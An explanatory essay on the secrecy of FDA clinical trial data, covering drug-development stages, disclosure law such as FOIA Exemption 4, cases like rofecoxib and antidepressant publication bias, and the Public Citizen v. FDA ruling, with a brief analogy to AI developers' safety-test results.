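# Secrecy of clinical trial data: repeated harmful trials, lost knowledge of how drugs work, and what carries over to AI

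## Who sees the results of drug trials

A clinical trial is an experiment on people. Some take a new drug, others usually take a placebo or an older drug, and researchers compare the two groups. The company or institution that runs the trial and owns its data is the sponsor. For new medicines, the sponsor is usually a drug company. In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), the legal scholars Morten and Kapczynski cite an estimate that industry pays for about 90% of the trials of investigational drugs and devices.

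No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the trial results and approved the drug. The FDA holds the records of a vast number of experiments on people. Other researchers, doctors and the trial participants cannot read most of these records. Lawyers and scientists have argued over this since at least the 1970s. Supporters of publication say patients are harmed when nobody outside the company and the FDA can check the results. Trial sponsors answer that they paid for the data and that rivals would profit from seeing them. AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, are in a comparable position with the results of their safety tests.

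### One drug from the laboratory to the FDA

Suppose a company is developing a hay-fever tablet with the code name H-12. It first tests the drug on cells and animals, mainly to find the dose at which it becomes poisonous. Only the company and its contractors read the laboratory reports from these tests. If the company drops H-12 at this point, it never has to tell even the FDA about the drug.

To give H-12 to people, the company must file an investigational new drug application (IND). National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* lists its three parts as pharmacology and toxicology (the animal results), the clinical part (the plan for the trial) and manufacturing. The FDA then has 30 days in which it can put the trial on hold. An ethics board also reads the trial plan, known as the protocol. The doctors who will run the trial receive a summary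 of what the company knows so far, normally under a promise of confidentiality, and the volunteers get a consent form. Nobody else receives any of these documents, and outsiders may not even learn that the IND exists. Under section 312.130 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FDA will not disclose an IND's existence unless it is already public. FindLaw's *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* has the same wording as of January 2025.

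Phase 1 comes next, usually with a few dozen healthy volunteers. FDA (2026) describes first-in-human trials as a way to settle matters such as dose and absorption. Phase 1 also gives the first look in humans at the drug's pharmacodynamics, meaning what the drug does to the body and how. H-12 blocks its target, the histamine receptor, a protein on the surface of cells through which histamine sets off sneezing and itching. Suppose that H-12 also blocks a channel in heart muscle that lets potassium out of the cells and so helps the heart to reset between beats. This would be an off-target effect, one that a drug has through a molecule other than the one it was designed to act on. Terfenadine, a real hay-fever drug, acted on both molecules, and it left the US market in the late 1990s after some patients developed dangerous heart rhythms.

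Suppose one volunteer faints and their heart tracing looks abnormal. The company has to send the FDA a safety report. Under an exception in section 312.130, the volunteer may ask the FDA for a copy of that report, but not for reports about other volunteers.

If the company continues, phase 2 tests H-12 on perhaps a few hundred people with hay fever to see whether it helps and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in several hundred to several thousand patients. From phase 2 onwards, US law generally requires the sponsor to enter the trial in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, so outsiders can at least find out that it is taking place. Most drugs that enter human trials fail at some stage. If the company gives up H-12 after phase 2 because of the heart tracings, the FDA keeps the file confidential. Another company with a similar molecule will see in the registry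 that the trial ended early, and perhaps a line about the reason.

If H-12 gets through phase 3, the company files a new drug application (NDA), which asks for permission to sell the drug and contains the full study reports and a summary. The summary must be about as detailed as a scientific journal article, according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile, and the FDA may show it to the outside experts on its advisory committees. Section 314.430 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) governs what the public can see. Until approval, the FDA does not disclose that an NDA exists unless the company has announced it. Even then, the data stay confidential, except that the head of the agency may release a summary of selected portions, for instance for a public committee meeting.

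Secrecy about the existence of a new drug application (NDA) has little practical effect, unlike secrecy about the trial data behind it. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), by the American consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), cites a study that found that in 2016 the public could already learn of 97.6% of applications, mostly from company press releases or stock-market filings within a week of submission.

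What becomes public depends on whether the FDA approves the drug. After an approval, section 314.430 makes summaries of the safety and effectiveness data available and specifies that these are not the full reports. After a refusal, the FDA sends the sponsor a complete response letter explaining why it will not approve the application as it stands. For a long time the agency published these letters only for drugs it later approved, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

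That practice has been unstable since 2025. The FDA released about 200 letters that July. In September it added 89 on pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It stopped in April 2026 after a legal challenge from industry, according to *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It later released 14 more (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*), but in November *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to be on hold. So whether the public would learn why the FDA rejected H-12 depends a good deal on the month of the rejection.

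### Four kinds of trial document

A single phase 3 trial of H-12 could yield four quite different documents, though people on both sides of the dispute speak of "the data" as if it were one thing. A reader would learn different things about the heart problem from each document.

A journal article is a few pages long, and the sponsor or its investigators decide what goes into it. They might write that patients tolerated H-12 well. A registry summary is a set of standard tables with totals for each group, and would show that five people fainted on H-12 and one on placebo. Readers can't examine the tracings in either document.

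A clinical study report is the long document that a trial's sponsor writes for regulators. *Transparency of Regulatory Data* (Egilman, Kapczynski and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a comprehensive account of the trial's methods and results, with appendices that include the protocol and its amendments, blank copies of the forms doctors used to record each patient's data, and the plan for the statistical analysis. It covers side effects and secondary outcomes in more detail than a journal article. Readers can also use it to compare the outcomes the sponsor planned to measure with those it chose to report, which they can't do from the article alone. For H-12, the study report would give the heart results for each dose.

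Patient-level data are the records of each participant, such as age, sex, laboratory results, benefits and harms. An outsider could use them to check whether the people who fainted were older or taking some other medicine, reclassify side effects that the sponsor had labelled oddly, and pool H-12 with trials of related drugs. These are also the documents that pose a real risk to privacy, since a determined reader might recognise a participant even after the sponsor has removed the names.

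In the United States, the FDA releases summaries, but anyone who wants the study report itself has to file a formal request under the Freedom of Information Act. Writing in 2021, Egilman and colleagues found no other way to get it. In January 2018 the agency started a pilot scheme to publish study reports for nine newly approved drugs, but it had published only one when it announced the end of the scheme in March 2020.

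### The rules that keep the files closed

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to give records to anyone who asks, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Under the current reading, as CSPI describes it, information other than trade secrets is exempt if the sponsor keeps it confidential and the agency has given an assurance that it will too. The Justice Department has advised agencies that they give this assurance implicitly if they say nothing when they receive the information. The FDA could therefore take much trial data out of the exemption by announcing in advance that it will publish them, but it does not do this.

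In 1999 a federal appeals court had to decide how far Exemption 4 protects the files of abandoned drugs. *It is Time* (Ünlü, 2010) cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) to show that the exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not by themselves require it to. Two other statutes prohibit disclosure.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information unless a law authorises the disclosure. Section 301(j) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is worded more narrowly. It forbids anyone to reveal a "method or process" that counts as a trade secret and that the FDA learned of through its regulatory work. Trial results, such as the number of patients who fainted, are not obviously a method or process. But since 1938 the FDA has read section 301(j) as covering the animal and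 human test data in a new drug application (NDA), and Ünlü quotes a commentator who acknowledges that it did so despite the literal wording.

How much these two statutes forbid is therefore debatable. Morten and Kapczynski argue that existing law would let the FDA publish safety and efficacy data on its own initiative if it rewrote its regulations. For the opposing view, they quote Jeffrey Francer and Natalie Turner, who hold that federal law has consistently protected what companies submit. CSPI is more cautious than Morten and Kapczynski, noting that most of the pre-approval disclosures it wants would require changes to the regulations and might also require Congress to act.

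The regulations on INDs and NDAs at least bind the FDA while they remain in force. Industry petitioners counted 127 letters on unapproved applications that the FDA had recently published, and said that in at least 36 cases nobody had previously made the application public, according to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*. If they are right, the FDA broke its own rule. The agency has since proposed to drop the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and the aims of its October 2026 Transparency Roadmap also include disclosures at the investigational stage, according to Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026).

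21 USC 355(l) does require the FDA to disclose safety and effectiveness information on request once a sponsor has abandoned an application, meaning that nobody is working or will work to get it approved. But a sponsor can prevent disclosure by saying that work continues, and CSPI reports that the FDA's policy in such cases is not to disclose the information.

### Degrees of openness, and the harms at issue

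Trial data can be shared in several ways without being made fully public, and an argument against one of them may not apply to another.

| Degree of openness | Who can read the results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | The company and its contractors | Animal tests on a drug that the company drops before filing an IND |
| Full secrecy | The sponsor and the regulator | The IND file of a drug that failed in phase 2 |
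| Controlled access | Named outsiders, under an agreement that limits what they do with the data | The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project |
| Publication | Anyone | Health Canada's website for clinical study reports |

Controlled access exists mostly because of patient-level data. Morten and Kapczynski, who want far more disclosure, would still restrict access to the most sensitive data in this way. Egilman and colleagues criticize the voluntary schemes because they cannot compel a company to take part. Health Canada, by contrast, has published study reports on new submissions since 2019, whether or not it approved the drug, and readers do not need to register. It does not publish patient-level data. A sponsor can also be protected without secrecy, for example through data exclusivity, a fixed period in which a regulator may not rely on one company's trial data to approve another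 company's version of the drug.

Critics say full secrecy causes three harms. First, another company, unaware of what H-12 did to the heart, may give a similar molecule to new volunteers and injure them in the same way. Second, if the hidden trials show that a drug works, a later trial may give some sick people a placebo to establish what the first sponsor already knew. Both are duplicate trials, meaning trials that put people at risk to answer a question that existing data, public or hidden, already answer. Third, knowledge is lost even if no second trial takes place. The H-12 file contains evidence about how a certain shape of molecule acts on a heart channel. Chemists working on quite different diseases could use that evidence, but they never see it.

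### Secrecy and failure to publish

Results can be missing from the literature without anyone having hidden them. A university doctor may finish a small trial, find nothing interesting, move to another hospital and never write the paper, or a journal may reject a dull result. Readers miss the results just as they would if a company had kept the report secret, but the problem needs a different remedy. A deadline and a fine might get the university trial into a registry, but they would not open an FDA file that a regulation keeps closed.

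A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a competent outsider who requested the results would get them. The university doctor might well send them, but the makers of H-12 would decline, and the FDA would cite Exemption 4.

Much of the evidence does not allow this test. Studies of missing trials usually take a list of registered trials, search the journals for each one and report how many have no article. This count combines researchers who forgot to publish with those who kept their results secret, so using it to measure the damage done by confidentiality overstates that damage by an unknown amount. In some cases, results were both unpublished and confidential. Egilman and colleagues name the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) and the epilepsy drug gabapentin (Neurontin) as cases where confidentiality concealed, among other things, the selective publication of trial results. The missing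 articles did harm in these cases partly because outsiders could not see the complete set of trials, which would have shown that some were missing from the journals.

Researchers also leave available data unread. Egilman and colleagues cite a survey of researchers who write Cochrane Reviews, which are systematic summaries of the medical evidence. Only 3% had obtained data from a regulator. Some of the others may have asked and been refused, but European and Canadian regulators do release study reports. When a trial repeats a question already answered in one of those reports, secrecy did not cause the repetition.

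## The case for publishing trial data

Three arguments support publishing trial data, and each justifies publishing a different amount. The first is that sponsors owe it to the people who took part in their trials. The second is that researchers outside both the company and the FDA have caught mistakes once they saw the data. The third is that volunteers in other companies' trials may face a danger that somebody has already discovered.

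### What a sponsor owes its participants

A healthy volunteer who faints after taking H-12 in phase 1 had no hay fever for the drug to relieve. The company probably paid them, but an ethics board would not normally let a company endanger healthy people just because they were willing to take the money. It allows the trial because the results may help patients later, and consent forms usually give this as the reason for the research. Supporters of publication reason from there:

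1. People who join a trial accept a risk, often with little prospect of benefit to themselves.
2. They accept it, and ethics boards allow it, on the understanding that others will learn from the result.
3. If the sponsor hides the result, others do not learn from it.
4. So a sponsor that hides the result breaks the terms on which people took part.

Gøtzsche (2011) goes further in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, arguing that participants, and through them society at large, are "the ultimate owners of trial data". He thinks this holds whether a company or a government paid for the trial, because patients' interests override commercial ones. The argument from consent doesn't depend on the claim about ownership, though, because a company can own its data and still have promised to report them.

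In 1990 the British researcher Iain Chalmers published *Underreporting Research Is Scientific Misconduct* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He argued that failing to publish an adequate account of a well-designed trial is misconduct, because doctors who see only part of the evidence may choose the wrong treatment. He held ethics boards, funders and journal editors responsible as well as investigators, and he wanted researchers to register trials at the start.

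The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of ethics for medical research, includes a similar duty. Under the 2024 text, researchers must make their results publicly available, including negative and inconclusive ones, and are accountable for doing so promptly, completely and accurately. The Declaration also places obligations on sponsors, but it is not a statute and does not specify how results must be published. A sponsor could arguably comply by posting only registry tables, so people who want study reports or patient-level data need a further argument.

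The third step in the argument from consent is too strong for drugs that reach the market. If the FDA approves H-12, the trials have helped people with hay fever even if no outsider reads the study reports. The argument works best when the company abandons the drug. Participants in those trials took the same risks, but the rest of the world may get only a registry entry from the research.

Consent also limits what a sponsor may release. Someone who agreed to help medical science did not necessarily agree to let strangers study their medical history. Gøtzsche is convinced that almost all participants would want others to have their anonymised data. Morten and Kapczynski cite a survey of trial participants as evidence that patients widely support sharing.

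### What outsiders have found

Gøtzsche argues that people outside the regulators need to check trial data because the regulators' own experts can't read it all. An application often runs to tens of thousands of pages, so regulators have to rely on the company's own tables and summaries. In RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), one patient's file was 1,438 pages long, and most of the other 4,500 patients' files ran to several hundred pages. After the European regulator had accepted the company's figures, an FDA scientist, Thomas Marciniak, went through 549 of the files and found that heart problems were missing from the results. The omissions favoured rosiglitazone by four to one.

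Marciniak worked for the FDA, so his case shows only how much a summary can leave out. Independent researchers found a heart risk in another diabetes drug, muraglitazar, by reanalysing its trial data after an FDA advisory committee had recommended approval in 2005. According to Morten and Kapczynski, both the committee and the agency had missed the risk. The drug never reached the market.

#### Rofecoxib

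Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a large trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and the second explanation prevailed at first.

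VIGOR could not settle the matter because it had no placebo group. Merck had run many other trials that had one, but the outside researchers who raised the alarm in 2001 did not have the full records of those trials. One of their comparisons used placebo patients from unrelated studies of heart disease prevention. The heart attack rate was 0.74% a year among the rofecoxib patients in VIGOR and 0.52% a year among those placebo patients. This was weak evidence, because people with arthritis differ in many ways from people in a prevention study.

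Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after another trial showed more heart attacks and strokes. That November, its chief executive told a US Senate committee that the combined data from before that trial had shown no difference in heart risk between rofecoxib and placebo (Medical Xpress, 2009). Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues tested that claim using trial data disclosed through lawsuits against the company.

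Ross and colleagues pooled the individual records of 20,152 people from all 30 of Merck's randomised, placebo-controlled trials of the drug, which lasted from four weeks to four years. They counted deaths from any cause, together with heart attacks, strokes and other harms from blood clots. They then added the trials in order of date, to see what an analyst with full access would have known at each point.

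HealthDay dated the first warning to nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. By December 2000, when Merck had finished 21 of the trials, people on rofecoxib had these events at about twice the rate of people on placebo, although there were so few events that chance could have explained the difference. By June 2001 the estimated increase had fallen to 35%, but with more data the result was statistically significant at the usual threshold. By the time of the withdrawal the estimate was 43%.

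Merck told MDedge that the analysis used flawed methods and reached the wrong conclusions. All of the researchers were working, or had worked, as consultants for people suing the company. That conflict of interest matters, but they had the data only because of the lawsuits. A better objection is that earlier publication might have changed less than the dates suggest. Doctors could read about VIGOR in 2000, and from April 2002 the label warned about heart attacks and strokes, yet many kept prescribing the drug. But at that time the theory about naproxen could still reassure them, and a comparison with placebo would have undermined it.

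Nobody knows how many people rofecoxib harmed. Morten and Kapczynski cite an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 serious cardiac events and tens of thousands of deaths. Gøtzsche puts the American figures at about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gives a worldwide estimate of 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes. That is probably too high, because it applies the excess risk from one long trial to all 80 million users, many of whom must have taken the drug only briefly.

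#### Antidepressants

The rofecoxib case might be exceptional, so a study that counted every trial in a whole class of drugs is useful. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients. For each trial, they looked for a matching journal article and compared its conclusion with the FDA's.

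According to the summary in *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and all but one of these had been published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were unpublished, 11 had appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result, and only three had been reported as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials and thought that 94% of them favoured the drug, whereas the FDA considered 51% of the 74 trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, though Turner and colleagues found that each drug still did better than placebo.

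*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* later extended the count to newer drugs, for a total of 105 trials. Journals had published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the rest.

*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that only nine of the original 74 trials were missing from the literature altogether. Another 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and these articles seldom said whether the drug had beaten placebo in each trial. So a reader could have found a mention of most of the trials that had no article of their own without learning that they had failed.

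The FDA knew about the failed trials and took them into account when it approved the drugs. Turner and colleagues could expose the gap because the agency releases its reviews of approved drugs, so their study is better evidence for the benefits of disclosure by a regulator than for the harm of FDA secrecy. Fuller evidence can also change treatment. According to Gøtzsche, the British body that writes treatment guidelines would have recommended antidepressants for childhood depression if it had seen only the published trials. It decided against them after the UK regulator made the unpublished reports available.

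#### How much hidden data usually changes

*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 comparisons of published and unpublished evidence on side effects. Eleven of them counted the side effects in the published and unpublished versions of the same trials. A researcher who relied on the published versions alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of the side effects, with a median of 64%.

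They also looked at 20 pooled analyses that researchers had run both with and without the unpublished data. The extra data made the estimate of risk more precise in 15 of them, but in most cases did not markedly change its direction or statistical significance. However, outsiders cannot tell without seeing the data which unpublished trials would reveal a serious harm like rofecoxib's.

### False alarms

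Outsiders can also find harms that don't exist. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If H-12 were harmless and someone compared it with placebo on 40 possible side effects, they would expect about two of the comparisons to look significant by chance. If a newspaper reported one of them, patients might stop taking a drug that was helping them.

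Rosiglitazone comes closest to a real example. In 2007 independent researchers pooled 42 trials, 27 of them unpublished, and concluded that the drug caused heart attacks and deaths from heart disease. They had the unpublished results because the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had settled a fraud case over a different drug and agreed to post its trial results online. Sales fell, and European regulators later suspended the drug while US regulators restricted it. An outside team then re-examined the RECORD trial and found no clear increase in risk, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions. Morten and Kapczynski cite a 2020 reanalysis of patient-level data from 33 trials, which again pointed to a higher heart risk than the summary data had suggested.

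Whether the 2007 alarm was false is therefore still debatable. But it came from professional researchers, and Gøtzsche reports that the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had already found the same problem in its own pooled analysis, which it sent to the American and European regulators in 2006. Neither agency published the analysis. A company executive had written about an earlier trial that went badly for rosiglitazone: "These data should not see the light of day to anyone outside of GSK."

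Sponsors can search through data for a convenient result too. The best-known case is a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. The drug failed on every outcome the investigators had planned to measure. The journal article switched to other outcomes and described paroxetine as effective, and doctors then wrote more than two million prescriptions a year for children. Independent researchers established the failure and the switch once they had the underlying data, which also showed a risk of suicidal behaviour.

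The remedy for both kinds of error is to publish the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Readers can then see which comparisons the sponsor chose in advance and treat the rest with suspicion, whoever made them. Morten and Kapczynski also propose that the FDA vet anyone who requests the more sensitive data. The danger of false alarms is a good reason to vet people who want patient-level data, but a poor reason to withhold study reports, because a sponsor can't convincingly rebut a bad analysis while keeping the evidence secret.

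### Volunteers in other companies' trials

If a second company unknowingly tests a molecule like H-12, it may write an honest consent form that doesn't mention the fainting. The volunteers can't give informed consent to a danger that only the first company and the FDA know about.

This argument holds only if similar molecules often do similar harm and the second company has no other way to learn what the first one found. The consumer group Public Citizen made the argument to an FDA task force in *Testimony Encouraging Greater FDA Transparency* (Lurie and Peabody). It warned that scientists may waste time and money "going down roads already proved to be dead ends", and that patients may face needless risk in research that is likely to fail. It did not estimate how often either might happen.

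Lurie and Peabody also noted that investors have better legal protection than patients. A company must tell its shareholders about matters that affect their investment, and they can sue if it misleads them. A patient considering a trial has no similar recourse.

They proposed that the FDA disclose the detailed results of every human trial, from phase 1 onwards, whether or not the agency approved the drug. A government review panel had made a similar proposal in 1977. It wanted Congress to declare that safety and effectiveness data are not trade secrets, and it believed companies would still have enough reason to invest in research.

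### Morten and Kapczynski's proposal

Researchers can already request trial data from the FDA under the Freedom of Information Act. Morten and Kapczynski have helped people make these requests for years, and they think the requests can't provide adequate access to the data, however well the agency handles them.

Requesters must describe the records they want, which is hard if they don't know what exists. In 2018 the FDA took an average of 127 days to process a complex request, and about 15% took more than 400. The agency received 449 requests for faster treatment that year and granted none. Large requests can cost tens of thousands of dollars in fees, not including any lawyer's bill. The FDA also lets the sponsor propose what to black out, and does not always check the proposals. Lurie and Peabody once received reports of liver injuries with many of the dates removed, so they could not work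 out how soon after taking the drug people had fallen ill. The agency had left the dates in for an earlier request about a different class of drugs.

Morten and Kapczynski's main example is the journalist Charles Seife, who in December 2016 asked the FDA for records of two trials of eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug it had approved against the advice of its own reviewers. The drug costs close to $1 million per patient per year. Seife sued in 2017 with help from lawyers at Yale and received more than 35,000 pages, but redactions made much of the data unusable. By mid-2020 most of what he wanted was still secret. A federal appeals court ruled for the FDA in 2022.

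They propose that the FDA publish data without waiting for a request. When it approves a drug, or soon after, it would release the protocols, the study reports and its own internal reviews. Early release matters because insurers and doctors decide in the first months whether to use a new drug, whereas Ross and colleagues' analysis of rofecoxib appeared five years after Merck withdrew the drug. For drugs already on the market, the agency would publish data on perhaps ten to twenty important ones a year. Patient-level data would stay under controlled access.

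The companies would prepare the public copies, removing genuine trade secrets and anything that could identify a patient. In 2001 the FDA estimated that this would cost about $124,000 for one investigational new drug application (IND), which is small compared with the cost of a trial. The agency would offset some of its own expense by spending less on information requests, which cost it $305 million between 2008 and 2017.

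Morten and Kapczynski admit that publishing trial data is useful only if somebody reads it. Checking a trial takes months of skilled work, and no company earns much by doing it. The two therefore expect that governments may have to pay for more of this work.

Their proposal covers only approved drugs. They say data on other drugs matter too, but the legal case for releasing them is different and companies may have a stronger claim to confidentiality. The proposal would have released the rofecoxib files in time to be useful. But if the maker of H-12 gave up on the drug after phase 2, its file would stay secret, and the second company's volunteers would be no better protected than they are now.

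## The case for keeping trial data confidential

In July 1993 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the FDA for every document on animal and human studies of abandoned prescription drugs like H-12, whose trials had stopped since January 1990 because of deaths, serious injuries or worrying animal results. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ended the dispute with its ruling in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1999). Schering, the drug company in the case, had to explain for each file what it would lose if rivals could read about its failures.

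### From 230 files to five

The FDA refused the request within a month. It had no central file of such trials and had not compiled the documents, according to Public Citizen's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*. After Public Citizen sued in January 1994, the agency searched its database and found 230 investigational new drug applications (INDs) that had generated safety reports and had since ended or gone on hold. The FDA argued that identifying which of them had stopped because of the safety problem would require a burdensome search by hand. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and the agency then decided that 14 of the 230 matched the request.

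Public Citizen announced in *Consumer Group Wins Access to Drug Data* (1998) that four companies had withdrawn their objections and that it had received tens of thousands of pages about their drugs. This is some evidence that companies don't always think a failed drug's file is worth a lawsuit. Two others, Hoechst Marion Roussel and Schering, maintained their objections. Hoechst Marion Roussel won because it persuaded the judge that it was still working on its drug. Schering conceded that it had abandoned its three drugs, which accounted for five INDs, and in March 1998 the judge ordered the FDA to release the documents.

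The judge relied on 21 USC 355(l), the provision on abandoned applications. The appeals court held that it covers only new drug applications (NDAs). Public Citizen objected that it made no sense to open the files of drugs that failed late but not those of drugs that failed early. Schering replied that Congress had written the provision as part of a 1984 law on generic drugs, which did not deal with investigational new drug applications (INDs). The court accepted this explanation without saying whether the distinction was wise. Most drugs fail before their sponsors file an NDA, so the holding puts most failures, including H-12, outside the provision.

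Whether Schering's files could stay confidential therefore depended on Exemption 4. Under the test courts then used, information a company had to submit was confidential if its release would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The FDA and Schering argued only the second point.

### The five Schering files

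Three of the INDs concerned a single antifungal drug. George Miller of Schering said in a sworn statement that the company had just begun human trials of a successor, designed using what it had learned from the failed drug. Existing products did not control this type of infection well, and several competitors were developing antifungals. Schering's files could save them much of the time and effort of producing a rival drug. Public Citizen answered that competitors would save only the time Schering had spent on a dangerous drug, and that this should not count as harm. The court disagreed and let the FDA withhold the information.

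The fourth IND was for a drug against allergic inflammation and asthma. Schering had at first believed that it inhibited leukotrienes, chemicals that narrow the airways during an allergic reaction. But according to Francis Cuss of Schering, the toxicity tests and human trials produced unexpected effects, which suggested that the drug might be reducing inflammation through a different mechanism. If so, its benefit may have come from an off-target effect, and Schering had found a possible new way to treat asthma by testing a drug that it then abandoned. The company went on to test related compounds. Cuss argued that the toxicity and human data together could lead a competitor to the same line of research.

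Public Citizen complained that Schering had not explained how studies of the old compound would lead anyone to the new ones. The court thought Cuss's account was specific enough and again ruled for Schering.

In Schering's asthma file, the unexpected effects were the clue to the drug's mechanism. Even a release limited to side effects might have revealed that secret, because a good pharmacologist can sometimes work out which molecule a drug acts on from its effects. This is a problem for supporters of publication such as Public Citizen, which had argued that a sponsor loses nothing when others read about a hazard, because companies don't want to copy a test that reveals one.

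The fifth IND concerned one of the four isomers (molecules with the same atoms arranged differently) in a blood-pressure medicine that Schering already sold. Ronald Garutti of Schering swore that the file would reveal basic research and that its toxicology data would apply to chemically similar drugs. He may well have been right, since critics of secrecy also say that toxicology results carry over to similar molecules. But he did not name a product that Schering stood to lose. The court found his claims too general and ordered the FDA to release the documents.

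Under the 1999 test, which is based only on competitive harm, the FDA will tend to release the least instructive files. The more other people could learn from a failed trial, the stronger the case for releasing the results, because more volunteers might avoid harm and more chemists might use the findings. But competitors could learn the same things, so the sponsor's claim to secrecy gets stronger too. If H-12 had failed only because it did not relieve hay fever, its maker would have lost little from the file's release, and relatively few researchers would have wanted it. If the trials had instead shown which part of the molecule blocks the heart channel, university chemists and rival companies would all have wanted the file, and the FDA could probably have withheld it.

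This is only a tendency. The blood-pressure file might have been as instructive as the asthma file, and Schering failed to keep it confidential because of a vague affidavit. Secrets also lose value over time. Schering was working on successors to its antifungal and asthma drugs at the time, and once a successor has reached the market or failed, competitors can probably learn much less from the old file.

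The appeals court told the trial judge to check whether the FDA could release any non-confidential parts of the four files. That would have been a useful test of whether safety warnings can be separated from trade secrets, but the parties settled in 2000, according to the docket for *Public Citizen Heal. v. FDA* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1994).

### Why the court would not weigh the safety of volunteers

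Public Citizen wanted the court to weigh the harm to Schering against the safety of people in future trials. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the majority, refused, holding that Congress had already balanced the public and private interests when it wrote Exemption 4. The public interest that counts under the Freedom of Information Act is learning "what the government is up to". If another company avoided a dangerous trial because it had read Schering's file, that would be a collateral benefit that judges could not consider.

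The argument against having judges weigh health benefits case by case has some merit. A company could not know when it submitted a file whether the file would stay confidential, and judges would have to estimate the medical value of data that few people outside the company had read.

But the rule applies no matter how serious the danger is. Public Citizen brought a separate suit for records on fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that caused irreversible liver damage and killed five patients in trials at the National Institutes of Health. *Sometimes the Silence Can Be Like the Thunder* (Lurie and Zieve, 2006) reports that Eli Lilly, the sponsor, said it would continue to develop the drug. In 1995 a court let the FDA withhold the records because releasing them might save Lilly's competitors time and money. The danger that closely related drugs could pose to participants in other trials played no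 part in the decision.

Judge Merrick Garland, later the US attorney general, agreed in 1999 that Schering should win, because Public Citizen had supported its safety argument with only three sentences in a 12-page affidavit. But he thought the court should have left open whether the public interest could be weighed against secrecy. Each side had addressed that question in a single clause of its brief, and nobody had raised it at the hearing. He also cited two earlier decisions in which the same court had called for a "rough balancing" of the two. Those decisions concerned the government's ability to obtain information, but Garland saw no reason to treat competitive harm differently. He wrote that under the majority's view, safety would not matter "even if disclosure were the only way to prevent the loss of human life".

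Lurie and Zieve, who both worked for Public Citizen, concluded that Congress should require courts to weigh health against property if the courts could find no basis for doing so.

### Whether the FDA would stop the second trial

The majority also said that volunteers might not need disclosure to protect them, because the FDA would already know of the risk from Schering's files. If a competitor filed an investigational new drug application for a trial that carried the same risk, the agency "could and presumably would" refuse to let the trial begin.

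If this is right, it answers much of the charge that secrecy endangers volunteers. The FDA sees the INDs of every company that tests a drug in the United States, and it can halt a trial at any time. It might protect volunteers better than publication, because a company could overlook a published warning but could not ignore an order to stop. To keep the second company from repeating Schering's mistake, the FDA could also ask it for an extra laboratory test without revealing whose results had prompted the request.

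Garland replied in a footnote that if the FDA does not block repeat trials, disclosure will reveal that it is failing in its duty, and trial participants and their doctors can then protect themselves. So the safety of volunteers is connected to what the government is up to, and the majority had no good reason to set it aside. His argument seems right, although it doesn't show how often the FDA lets a known hazard through. Outsiders can't easily find out, because they would have to compare the confidential files of two companies. The majority acknowledged in a footnote that the FDA's claim to have a more direct way of protecting volunteers did not settle the facts.

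The safeguard doesn't cover every trial. If the second company tests its drug abroad without filing an IND, the FDA has no power to stop it and may never hear of the trial. The local regulator will decide whether to allow the trial, and it won't know what happened to Schering's volunteers unless Schering also applied there or the FDA warns it in confidence.

Related compounds are a problem even within the United States. An FDA reviewer would probably recognise a near-copy of H-12. But a nausea drug might resemble H-12 only in the part that blocks the heart channel, and its file might go to reviewers who had never worked on hay-fever drugs. They would have to think of the comparison, find the old file and judge whether the new drug posed the same danger. Reviewers who were too cautious might also block a safe drug, and its maker could not properly contest the comparison without seeing the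 evidence.

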